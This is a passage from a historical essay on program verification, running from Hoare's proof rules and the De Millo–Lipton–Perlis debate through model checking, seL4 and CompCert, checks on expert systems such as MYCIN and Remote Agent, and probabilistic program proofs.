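1. For the invariant to be true after q := 0, x = r + y × 0 must be true before.
2. For that to be true after r := x, x = x + y × 0 must be true before. This holds for all numbers, so the first two lines establish the invariant whatever the inputs are.
3. Inside the loop, for the invariant to be true after q := q + 1, x = r + y × (q + 1) must be true before.
4. For that to be true after r := r − y, x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1) must be true before. The right-hand side simplifies to r + y × q, so this is the invariant again. Every pass therefore keeps it true. (The subtraction never gives a negative number, because the computer enters the loop only if y ≤ r.)
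5. When the loop ends, the invariant is true and y ≤ r is false. So x = r + y × q and r < y.

Hoare's fully formal version of the proof has 12 lines, each with the rule that justifies it, so a reader can check the proof without insight into division.

The proof does not show that the program finishes. If y is 0, each subtraction leaves r unchanged and the loop runs forever. The triple is still true because it covers only runs that end, just as "if there is a burglary, there is an earthquake" is true on every night without a burglary. Hoare acknowledged that these rules could not show that a program stops. Turing's method can show that this one stops if y is at least 1, because r then falls by at least 1 on every pass and cannot go below zero. "y is at least 1" must then become a precondition.

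The proof also depends on how the computer does arithmetic. Every computer has a largest number it can represent, and computers differ in how they handle results above it. On a toy machine whose largest number is 3, adding 3 and 1 might halt the program, give 3 or give 0. Hoare chose nine rules of arithmetic that hold in all these cases, so the division proof applies to all of them. A programmer who relies on one particular behaviour has to state it as an assumption.

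The assignment rule also assumes that different variable names refer to different places in memory. Under the rule, y keeps its value after x := y + 1, but if x and y are two names for the same place, y changes too, as Brian Hayes explained in American Scientist (2002). Keeping track of such interactions makes a proof about a real program much more tedious than the division example suggests. Hoare had already listed pointers, a common way of giving one memory location several names, among the features that would cause real difficulty.

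### Would anybody believe the proofs?

Ten years after Hoare's article, the same journal published an attack on the whole project, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. In it, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that the verifiers had misunderstood why people believe mathematics. A mathematician with a new proof tells colleagues, who look for mistakes. Referees read it, other mathematicians find simpler versions, and people use the theorem in their own work. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through this process, which also exposes errors. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

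De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do any of this for a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. The proof would be long but shallow, with no ideas that a colleague might enjoy or reuse, so people would have to accept it on blind faith. They also doubted that anyone could build the verifier.

Their complaints about specifications have held up better. The requirements for a division routine fit on one line and never change, but the payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates. They said that the requirements of real systems could change daily or even hourly. A one-line change to a program might make its old proof useless. People's wishes are informal and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no formal proof can cover.

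De Millo and colleagues also asked what people believe when they believe a theorem. On what they called the classical view, people believe that a complete formal proof exists in principle, even if nobody will ever write it down, and the theorem is simply true or false. On the probabilistic view, any very long proof is at best probably correct, so mathematicians might as well say so and accept proofs that establish a theorem only with high probability. Their example was Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which has a tiny chance of error. They linked this view to engineering, where "reliable" never means "perfect", and wanted programmers to aim for reliability.

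Long proofs worried them because each added step could introduce an error. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a 100-step proof has a 99 percent chance of being free of errors, but a 20,000-step proof has only a 14 percent chance.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, had already replied to a 1977 conference version of the paper. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he called it "a very ugly paper" and said that it confused the mathematical notion of "probable" in Rabin's test, which has nothing to do with human mistakes, with the chance that mathematicians have overlooked an error in a proof. This is a good objection, because the error in Rabin's test comes from the program's random choices, while doubt about a long proof comes from the reader's limited evidence.

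Dijkstra also denied that program proofs had to be long and ugly, or that nobody discussed them, since he and his colleagues exchanged them all the time. That was true of the small, elegant programs he wrote about, but it did not answer the point about payrolls.

W. D. Maurer gave a more useful answer in 1979, which Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan quote in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009). Maurer argued that people could trust a verifier without reading its proofs, just as programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. Maurer also separated two questions that De Millo and colleagues had treated as one. For a program to be correct, it must meet its specification, which can be proved, and the specification must describe what the users want, which has to be judged informally.

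### Searching every state

Meanwhile, other researchers developed a way to verify programs without anybody having to write a proof. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, it began in 1977, when Amir Pnueli introduced a temporal logic for programs. Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that it can express how a system should behave over time. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, invented model checking, in which a computer tests such a requirement against every state a finite system can reach.

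Suppose two programs both need files A and B. The first locks A and then B, while the second locks B and then A. Each releases both files when it finishes, and later starts again. At any moment each program holds no files, one file or both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The locks rule out the three in which both programs would hold the same file, leaving six possible states.

The requirement is that at least one program can always take a step. The model checker starts from the state where neither program holds a file and lists the states that can come next. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It finds six states. In one of them, the first program holds A and waits for B, while the second holds B and waits for A, so neither can take a step. The model checker then prints the steps that led to this state, called a counterexample trace. In this trace, the first program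 locks A, then the second locks B. If both programs lock A first, the system has only five reachable states and never gets stuck. Because the search covered all five, it counts as a proof that the system meets the requirement.

Even after the repair, the requirement "whenever the second program requests the files, it eventually gets them" is false. The counterexample is a cycle in which the first program can lock and release the files forever while the second waits. The programmer can exclude it only by changing the system or adding an assumption, for instance that the operating system serves waiting programs in turn.

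Model checking becomes difficult when a system has many possible states. Twenty programs with three states each can have about 3.5 billion combined states, and a circuit with 100 one-bit memory cells can have about 10³⁰. Researchers learned to represent huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing them, and by 1990 they could check some circuits with more than 10²⁰ states. Even so, model checkers often run out of time or memory.

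Chip companies were using model checkers by the mid-1990s, and in the early 2000s two languages based on Pnueli's logic became industry standards. The *Communications* column attributes this success to cost. A model checker usually proves a few properties, such as the absence of deadlock, rather than the correctness of the whole design. But it does most of the work automatically, and mistakes in a manufactured chip are very hard to correct.

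These methods also determined what counted as a verification result. A tool based on Hoare's rules generates verification conditions and marks each one as proved or not proved. "Not proved" may mean that the program is wrong, that the programmer's assertions are too weak, or that the tool stopped before finding a proof. A model checker either confirms that a property holds or produces a trace showing how it is violated, unless it runs out of resources. Neither kind of tool estimates how often the program will fail, and a program that had passed a million tests still counted as unverified.

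### Who paid for mechanical proof

Much of the money for program proofs came from the American military, which had a reason to want guarantees without exceptions. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, including people with different security clearances. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces how this led to the "security kernel", a small part of the operating system that controls all access to information, and to mathematical models of security. In the best-known of these, the Bell–LaPadula model, users cannot read anything above their clearance, and a program that has read secret data cannot write to a less secret file.

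Even if leaks are rare in ordinary use, a spy looks for the one route that the testers missed, whereas a proof covers every route in the model. The National Security Agency paid for much of the research just as other funding was running out, according to Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (2002). In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria for secure computers that reserved the highest rating for systems with a formally verified design.

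The proofs covered only the communication routes that the models described. Two programs that cannot share files may still be able to communicate if one fills the disk or slows the machine in a pattern the other can detect. Designers found they could never remove all of these "covert channels". Verified systems also arrived late and cost too much, and customers lost interest.

Both publications review or draw on the work of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) is the main history of the subject. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), MacKenzie distinguishes two ideals of proof. In a formal proof, each step follows a fixed rule that a machine could check, and the proof's authority comes from logic. A rigorous argument is what mathematicians normally publish, and it succeeds if it convinces experts. De Millo and colleagues had defended rigorous argument against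 advocates of formal proof. The military's need to predict what its computers would do brought money and staff to formal proof.

The difference between the two ideals once led to a lawsuit. In the 1980s a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses. As MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*, its developers set out to specify the chip formally and to prove formally that the detailed design met the specification. But they relied on informal argument and testing for some of the steps from specification to circuit. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the chip, sued the ministry in 1991 over the claim that VIPER was proved correct. The company went into liquidation before a court could decide what "proved" meant. In a 2003 talk, *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, MacKenzie spoke of the first litigation about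 the meaning of mathematical proof.

### Proofs of real systems

Times Higher Education's critic was already being unfair to the chip industry in 2002 when concluding, in a review of MacKenzie's book, that 50 years of work had produced nothing of significant practical use. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely had found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a few entries were missing from a table the circuit used for division. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion, so a million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of revealing it. According to Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*, the recall cost about $475 million, and formal methods became a more valued part of engineering afterwards.

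Intel went on to prove many of its arithmetic circuits correct. For the 2008 Core i7 processor, its engineers relied mainly on proof to check the part that executes basic instructions, and dropped the usual programme of tests for that part.

Two software projects of the same period showed that people could also prove substantial programs correct. In France, Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. An Australian team verified seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Both projects used a proof assistant, a tool like Lean for writing and checking formal proofs. Their developers and Intel's engineers published the following figures in 2009.

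| | Intel Core i7 execution unit | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | about 20 person-years | about 3 person-years | about 20 person-years, of which 11 were for the proof itself and 9 for general tools |
| Size | more than 2,000 kinds of instruction | 42,000 lines, of which 14 percent are the compiler and 76 percent the proof | 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof |
| What the proof establishes | The design gives the specified result for each instruction | The compiled program behaves as the C program does, if the C program has a defined meaning | The C code never does anything that the specification rules out |
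| What the proof assumes | The manufactured chip matches the design, and the surrounding circuits behave as described | The descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate; the proof assistant, parser, assembler and linker work | The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of low-level code work |

The seL4 team needed about two person-years to design and write the kernel, so the proof took roughly nine times as much work as the program. People wrote the proof by hand, before AI systems could write such proofs. That effort helps explain the reputation that Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes, that formal methods take far too long and require a doctorate.

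The imaginary verifier that De Millo and colleagues described in 1979 produced 67 lines of proof for each line of program. Dijkstra had ridiculed a similar ratio in the 1977 version of their paper. The ratio is about 23 for seL4 and between 5 and 6 for CompCert, so De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic, but by less than Dijkstra's ridicule suggests.

The proofs did make the software better. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah found bugs in every compiler they tested with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares how different compilers translate them. A reader's comment on Lipton's retrospective, *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), quotes their report that after six years of processor time they had found no case in which the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code. De Millo and colleagues had predicted that no verifier would ever return "VERIFIED"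 for a real-life program. CompCert and seL4 showed that this prediction was wrong.

They had also assumed that people would have to read a proof to trust it. A proof assistant such as Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, accepts a step only if it passes a check by a small logical core. The 20,000 steps in the earlier calculation then no longer have separate chances of being wrong, because the same few rules apply to all of them. The *Communications* column concedes that De Millo and colleagues were right about the need for a social process, but points out that this process can now concentrate on the core. Experts examine that small program once, which gives people more reason to trust every proof it checks.

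Asperti and colleagues suggest, following MacKenzie, that a proof had always both certified that a theorem was true and explained why. A computer can now do the certifying and leave mathematicians to look for an explanation. They also reject the argument that formal proofs are impossibly long, because a proof can cite theorems that the computer has already checked instead of reducing everything to the axioms. By 2009 people had written formal proofs of results such as the four-colour theorem in 30,000 to 75,000 lines.

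They found some irony in De Millo and colleagues' analogy, in which a specification corresponds to a theorem and a program to its proof. Builders of proof assistants were already using almost the same idea, the Curry–Howard correspondence. In programming, a type is a label such as "whole number" that limits what values an expression can have. If the types are expressive enough, "takes any list and returns the same items in sorted order" is a type too. A program of this type is a proof that any list can be sorted, and a computer can check that proof the way compilers routinely check types. Coq, the proof assistant used for CompCert, works this way.

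By 2019, Lipton had mixed feelings about the 1979 paper, but he still thought that a proof should explain and not merely certify. The paper's argument about large, changing systems has held up fairly well. The computer scientist Harry Lewis, whom Lipton quotes, observed that verification had become common for hardware but remained rare for large software systems. A kernel has a stable specification and thousands of users who depend on it, but few billing systems have either.

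Hoare's views moved in the same direction. In a 1996 paper quoted on the blog of Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, Hoare admitted that the problem of program correctness had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted". Software mostly worked, even though hardly anybody had proved it correct. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) called it a basic mistake to have treated proof and testing as rivals, since each provides evidence that the other lacks. At Microsoft he had found programmers using assertions to catch errors during overnight tests, rather than to prove programs correct.

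Hoare had expected a fatal accident to persuade industry to take up proof, but hackers did so instead. A fault that affects one input in nine billion hardly matters if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can find that input and send it every time. Hoare thought that no reasonable set of tests could remove such faults, and that removing them required analysing the program's text. The military had long wanted proofs as a defence against attackers, and by then every company with a website had the same reason to want them.

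### A proved program on a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it. A program is a causal model of the algorithm, and it makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. People learn how physical things behave from experience, which can never give the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that supporters of verification had made a "category mistake".

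His argument would apply to the division program. The five steps prove that r + y × q equals x at the end, provided that each assignment changes its variable as the rule describes. On a real computer, r is a pattern of electric charges. If a cosmic ray altered one of them between two instructions, the program would give a wrong answer even though the proof contains no mistake.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verifying programs is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is true in every case, then any program meets it, including one that runs on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. Verifying programs is therefore possible. This refutes the claim logically, but only by using a specification that requires nothing, while Fetzer's point concerned specifications that require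 a machine to do something.

The better reply is that the proofs were always conditional. Hoare wrote in 1969 that a proof applies only if the computer conforms to the axioms, and that the reliability of the electronics would remain a limit. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, returned to the dispute in March 2025 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, where he wonders how a trained logician came to make the argument. Verifiers routinely state assumptions about the physical world. Someone who verifies a security system, for example, usually assumes that nobody can break the encryption. Paulson thinks every such assumption needs attention, though not necessarily a formal proof. Engineers can test a chip, shield it from radiation or run three copies and compare the results.

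Fetzer was therefore right that a proof cannot guarantee what a machine will do, but he was wrong to infer that the idea of verification is confused. A proof is certain only relative to its specification and its assumptions about the environment, but engineers can use it to identify exactly which assumptions they still have to check.

A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof makes false assumptions about the computer's arithmetic. In a 1980s textbook, Jon Bentley proved the correctness of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle item and ruling out half of what remains. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that this program, and a version in Java's standard library, failed on lists of about a billion items or more. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the result. In lists that long, the sum could exceed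 the largest integer the computer could store, but Bentley's proof had assumed that integers had no limit.

Even CompCert had a problem of this kind. The Csmith researchers found that it sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof was correct, but its description of the processor did not include the limit. The assembler, a separate program, rejected the instruction. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 exposed a much larger omission. Processors save time by carrying out some instructions before it is certain that they are needed, and this leaves traces that an attacker can detect by measuring delays. Proofs about software rely on the official descriptions of what instructions do, which leave out those traces.

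Proving more can reduce such gaps. In 2013 the seL4 team checked the compiled kernel against the C code for one type of processor, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. But there is always a lowest level that somebody has to describe without proof, and Hoare accepted in 2009 that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification either. The division program's specification is one line that anyone can compare with what they learned at school, but for the French railway's payroll, somebody would have had to confirm more than 3,000 pay rates with the people who set them.

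## How were logic-based AI programs checked?

The builders of expert systems faced a harder version of the French railway's problem, because nobody had written down a doctor's rules before. They stored knowledge as logical rules but seldom verified their programs by logic. They used logic to check whether the rules were consistent with one another, and relied on tests and specialists' opinions to judge whether the advice was good.

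Culbert, of NASA's Johnson Space Center, thought rule-based systems might be easier to verify than conventional programs, provided that their builders documented the requirements. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert surveyed 70 people, nearly all developers and most in aerospace, for *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*. They found that 52 percent of the systems had no documented requirements, and so no specification to prove anything against. Two-thirds of the respondents tested what the program did, and 59 percent had a specialist read the rules. Three-quarters judged their system less accurate than they had expected.

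In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high. They also describe a NASA program that helped flight controllers diagnose electrical faults on the Space Shuttle. One of its two test methods used about ten special cases, and its developers considered testing finished if the program passed them all.

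### Checking rules against one another

ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating cancer patients in experimental programmes. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a tool that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the specialists were still writing them. The tool listed every combination of the facts mentioned in a group of rules and worked out which rules applied to each combination. Here is a simplified example with four invented rules.

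1. If the blood count is normal, give the full dose.
2. If the blood count is normal and this is the first treatment, give the full dose.
3. If the blood count is low and the patient has had radiation, give half the dose.
4. If the blood count is low and this is the first treatment, give three-quarters of the dose.

| Blood count | First treatment? | Radiation? | Rules that apply | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
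| normal | yes | yes | 1 and 2 | full |
| normal | yes | no | 1 and 2 | full |
| normal | no | yes | 1 | full |
| normal | no | no | 1 | full |
| low | yes | yes | 3 and 4 | half or three-quarters |
| low | yes | no | 4 | three-quarters |
| low | no | yes | 3 | half |
| low | no | no | none | none |

Rule 2 is redundant because rule 1 gives the same dose to every patient rule 2 covers. Rules 3 and 4 contradict each other for a patient with a low count who has had radiation and is starting treatment. The last row shows a missing rule. The real tool found gaps that ONCOCIN's cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the contradictions and redundancies it found came from rules filed under the wrong drug or treatment.

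Suwa and colleagues held that, of these faults, only a contradiction is certain to be an error. A redundant rule may do no harm until somebody changes rule 1 and forgets rule 2, although a program with certainty factors would count the same evidence twice. A gap may be a case that never arises. For example, if a group of rules mentioned sex and pregnancy, the tool would report a missing rule for pregnant men. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) therefore treats all such findings as symptoms of possible errors. Rule 2 might be redundant only because somebody left a condition out of rule 1, in which case deleting rule 2 would be the wrong repair.

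Later tools also followed chains of rules. They could detect circular rules, such as "anyone with a degree is a graduate" and "any graduate has a degree", which might make a program loop forever. They could also find contradictions that comparing rules in pairs would miss. For example, if anyone enrolled in a graduate course is a graduate student, and anyone enrolled in an undergraduate course is an undergraduate, then a student enrolled in both kinds of course is both. The tool reports a contradiction if someone has specified that nobody can be both.

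Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. Preece and colleagues describe a set of 144 rules about 49 facts, each with three possible values. A full table would have 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³. Their tool, COVER, examined only about 11,000 combinations. It started with the smallest and ignored facts that no existing rules connected. As a result, it could miss a gap if the specialists had overlooked a connection between two facts.

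### Consistent rules can be false

The eight-row table is a small example of formal verification. Because it covers every case, it either proves that no patient gets two different doses or gives a counterexample. But any sensible set of dosing rules should have that property, whatever the right doses are.

Suppose someone swapped "normal" and "low" throughout the four rules. The program would now give the full dose to patients with low blood counts, which could be dangerous. The tool would still report the same redundancy, contradiction and gap, and once someone had repaired them, it would report no problems.

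In logic, a set of sentences is consistent if they are all true in at least one possible world. Even rules 3 and 4 are consistent in this sense, since both are true in a world where no patient meets both sets of conditions. The tool applied a stricter test by looking for any patient who could receive conflicting advice, but it never compared the rules with the actual world. A contradiction shows that at least one rule is wrong, but medical knowledge is needed to identify which.

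In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece describes an experiment on how many mistakes such checks catch. Researchers at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule program about chip manufacturing. A simple checker found 38 percent of the specification faults and 27 percent of the design faults. Testing by hand did much better, but the program was small enough to test exhaustively, which few industrial programs are, and the checker only compared rules in pairs.

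The checks also treated rules as sentences of logic, whose order does not matter, but a program has to apply them in some order. In the dosing example, a program that stops at the first applicable rule gives half the dose if rule 3 comes before rule 4, and three-quarters if it comes after. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) ran into this problem when they tried to verify a real set of 104 rules. The rules were a prototype for detecting faults in the jet-propelled backpack that NASA astronauts used on spacewalks.

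The attempt failed because the program worked only if the computer applied certain rules in the order they appeared in the file. The software that ran the rules happened to do so, but its manual warned that this was not guaranteed. Rushby and Crow also found that the program went into an endless loop if it received no commands. If it received several at once, it reported, without having tested anything, that the backpack was working. They called the belief that one can understand such rules without knowing how the computer runs them "a dangerous, but widespread, delusion".

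Rushby and Crow's example may make rule-based programs look worse than they were. The backpack program followed a fixed procedure, which rules express badly, and Rushby and Crow reproduced it in 100 lines of BASIC. They doubted that it was AI, but noticed that most examples in the textbook for its rule language were similar.

Gamble, Roman and colleagues (1991) tried to go beyond consistency checks. In *Applying Formal Verification Methods to Pure Rule-Based Programs*, they argued that informal checks could not guarantee reliability, and developed a way to prove that a rule-based program meets a formal specification. Preece later found few documented proofs that such a program met its users' requirements. He thought formal specifications of those requirements would rarely be complete and correct, because people built expert systems for problems that nobody could define precisely.

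### How specialists judged MYCIN

Nobody had a formal specification of the right treatment for meningitis, so MYCIN's developers evaluated the program with an experiment. An earlier study of its advice on blood infections had been hard to interpret because the judges disagreed about the best treatment and might have been biased, since they knew which advice was the program's. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a second study in which the judges did not know that a computer was involved.

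A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's rules for meningitis chose ten varied and difficult cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor (a "resident") and a medical student each prescribed drugs for every patient from a written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case, and put them in a standard format and a random order. Eight outside specialists then decided what they would have prescribed themselves, and rated each of the ten as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as "acceptable".

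| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
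| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the specialists, and thought it did well partly because it never left a rare disease out of consideration. In a case of tuberculous meningitis, five of the nine human prescriptions included no drug that would have worked.

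The judges often disagreed with one another, so MYCIN's 65 percent does not mean that a third of its advice was bad. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. The score also does not estimate how often doctors would accept MYCIN's advice in everyday use, because the ten cases were deliberately hard and Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine ones.

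The judges never saw MYCIN's rules. They compared its prescriptions with those of doctors, just as they would have done for a learned system. The result reflected the combined effect of all the rules, including the faults in the program's certainty factors. It was evidence about the program's advice on cases like these ten, but it could not rule out a dangerous prescription for another patient.

### Remote Agent

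Model checking had more success with Remote Agent, an AI program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, about 60 million miles from Earth. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes its three components: a planner that turned general goals into a schedule of activities, an executive that issued the commands, and a diagnostic program that watched for faults and suggested remedies.

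In 1997, while the program was still in development, a NASA team checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues recount in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Checking the model took about another week, and SPIN took at most 20 seconds on each version. They found five errors, four of which arose because tasks running at the same time could interrupt one another at unexpected moments.

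One of the errors was in a task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. A counter recorded each change, so that the task would not miss one that happened while it was busy. SPIN found this sequence:

1. The task looks at the counter, finds no new changes and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, something changes and the counter goes up.
3. The task falls asleep anyway and misses the change.

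The team suggested preventing any interruption between the look at the counter and the sleep.

Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70 percent of its objectives by the next morning, when the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two tasks in the executive had deadlocked. One had missed a signal that arrived just before it went to sleep, and the other was waiting for a signal from the first. This timing had never occurred in more than 300 hours of testing the whole system on the ground.

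The mistake was the same as the one SPIN had found two years earlier, but in a different part of the program. The programmers had written that part after the 1997 check, and nobody had run a model checker on it. Havelund and colleagues explain that the 1997 project was meant to evaluate the method, and that they lacked the resources to verify the whole executive.

After the failure, the same NASA group tried to find the fault over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a small model of those lines, and by Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. Model checking could therefore have found this fault before the flight, although the search was easier afterwards because the group knew that a fault existed and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The group had simplified both models by hand,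 without proving that every error in the program would appear in the model, so finding no deadlock in the model would not have proved that the program had none.

Remote Agent's developers wrote a fix, but the mission team decided not to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. The program achieved its remaining objectives that Friday with the fault still in place.

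These checks concerned how tasks shared information, a problem in many ordinary programs, and did not establish that Remote Agent's plans were good. Menzies and Pecheur point out that AI programs of this type can be well suited to model checking because they reason from explicit models that are already fairly simple. The models used for automatic diagnosis, for instance, needed little adaptation.

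### Reading and repairing rules

When an expert system gave bad advice, people could often find out why. TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, let a specialist who disagreed with a diagnosis trace the diagnosis to the rules that produced it, then change, delete or add a rule. After a change to ONCOCIN, its builders could recheck only the affected rules. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents said that changes to their systems only occasionally caused unexpected behaviour.

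Reading the rules was less reliable for finding mistakes before they did harm. Preece calls inspection the most common check on expert systems in business, and arguably the least reliable. A specialist may approve each rule without noticing what several of them do together. The developers Kelley and colleagues interviewed generally tested rules one at a time and did not try to cover their interactions. Specialists may also be poor judges of their own rules, because they do not always solve problems the way they think they do.

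Fixing one rule or one line of code did not correct or prevent the same mistake elsewhere. Remote Agent's programmers knew about the error SPIN had found in 1997 and how to fix it, but they still made the same error in code they wrote afterwards.

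## How was probability brought into program proofs?

The Deep Space 1 team decided not to send its fix to the probe, partly because the deadlock seemed very unlikely to happen again. The model checker had shown that the deadlock was possible but could not calculate its probability. Researchers had been working on proofs about probability since the late 1970s, long before neural networks became widespread, mainly because they needed them for programs that deliberately make random choices.

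### Programs that may be wrong

The primality test that De Millo and colleagues cited in 1979 is a program of this kind. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) presents a way to test whether a very large number n is prime, which the general methods of the time could not always do for numbers around 10⁶⁵. The test picks a random number b between 1 and n − 1 and first checks the remainder when bⁿ⁻¹ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. For n = 15 and b = 2, the remainder of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is 4, so 15 cannot be prime. Rabin calls 2 a "witness" that 15 is composite. The number 4 passes this check but fails a second one, because 4⁷ − 1 = 16,383 shares the factor 3 with 15. Of the numbers from 1 to 14, only 1 and 14 pass both checks.

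Rabin proved that for every composite n above 4, at least three-quarters of the possible choices of b are witnesses. The program picks k values of b at random, answers "composite" if any of them is a witness and answers "prime" otherwise. The answer "composite" is therefore always right. A composite number passes as prime with probability at most 1/4ᵏ, which for 50 picks is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The three-quarters figure can't be raised much, since for 652,969,351 only 75.13 percent of the choices are witnesses.

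The bound describes the procedure, which with 50 picks makes on average at most one mistake in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, even if somebody tests the same composite number every time. Rabin did not need to assume anything about which numbers people would test. The bound does not mean that a number that passes 50 picks is prime with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, a reading Rabin called nonsensical because a number is either prime or not.

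No yes-or-no property captures what is good about this program. "It always answers correctly" is false, because a run that tests 15 gives the wrong answer if it happens to pick only 1 and 14. The weaker claim "it can answer correctly" is true, but it also holds for a program that decides by tossing a coin. The test is still too useful to reject, since cryptographic systems rely on random tests like Rabin's because tests that make no random choices are too slow for generating keys, according to *Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* (2026).

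Communication protocols raise the same problem. If two devices transmit at once, their signals collide, and if both then wait equally long, they collide again. Wi-Fi devices avoid this by waiting for a random time. In logic, "one of them eventually gets through" is still false, because both could pick the same waiting time every time. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, say a typical requirement for such protocols is that the devices eventually resolve the conflict "with probability 1".

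### From conditions to numbers

Dexter Kozen developed a mathematical theory of programs that make random choices in papers published between 1979 and 1985. An ordinary program turns one state of the computer's memory into another, whereas a program in Kozen's theory turns one probability distribution over states into another. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020) illustrates this with a program that sets x to 0 and then, as long as x is 0, sets it to the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. At first, x is 0 with probability 1. Each pass through the loop moves half of the probability remaining on x = 0 to x = 1, so 1/2ⁿ remains after n passes. The program stops with probability 1, after two passes on average, although no fixed number of passes is certain to be enough.

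Whether even a short program stops can depend on a deep theorem. Dahlqvist and colleagues describe a program that takes random steps on a grid until it returns to its starting point. It stops with probability 1 on a two-dimensional grid, but with probability less than 1 on a three-dimensional grid.

Kozen also found a way to reason backwards through a program, as Hoare did. He replaced each condition with a number, 1 if the condition is true and 0 if false. The average of that number over many runs is the probability that the condition holds. Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver and others developed this into a method for writing proofs. They call a number that depends on the program's variables an "expectation". The weakest pre-expectation of an expectation R is the average value R will have after the program runs, expressed in terms of the variables' initial values.

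Morgan, in *The Generalised Substitution Language extended to probabilistic programs*, gives these rules:

- For an assignment x := E, replace x with E in R. This is Hoare's rule, applied to a number.
- For a program that runs S with probability p and T otherwise, work out the pre-expectations of S and T separately, and add p times the first to 1 − p times the second.

Morgan's first example sets x to −y with probability 1/3 and to y otherwise. How likely is it that x ends up at least 0? Writing [x ≥ 0] for the number that is 1 if x ≥ 0 and 0 if not, the rules give

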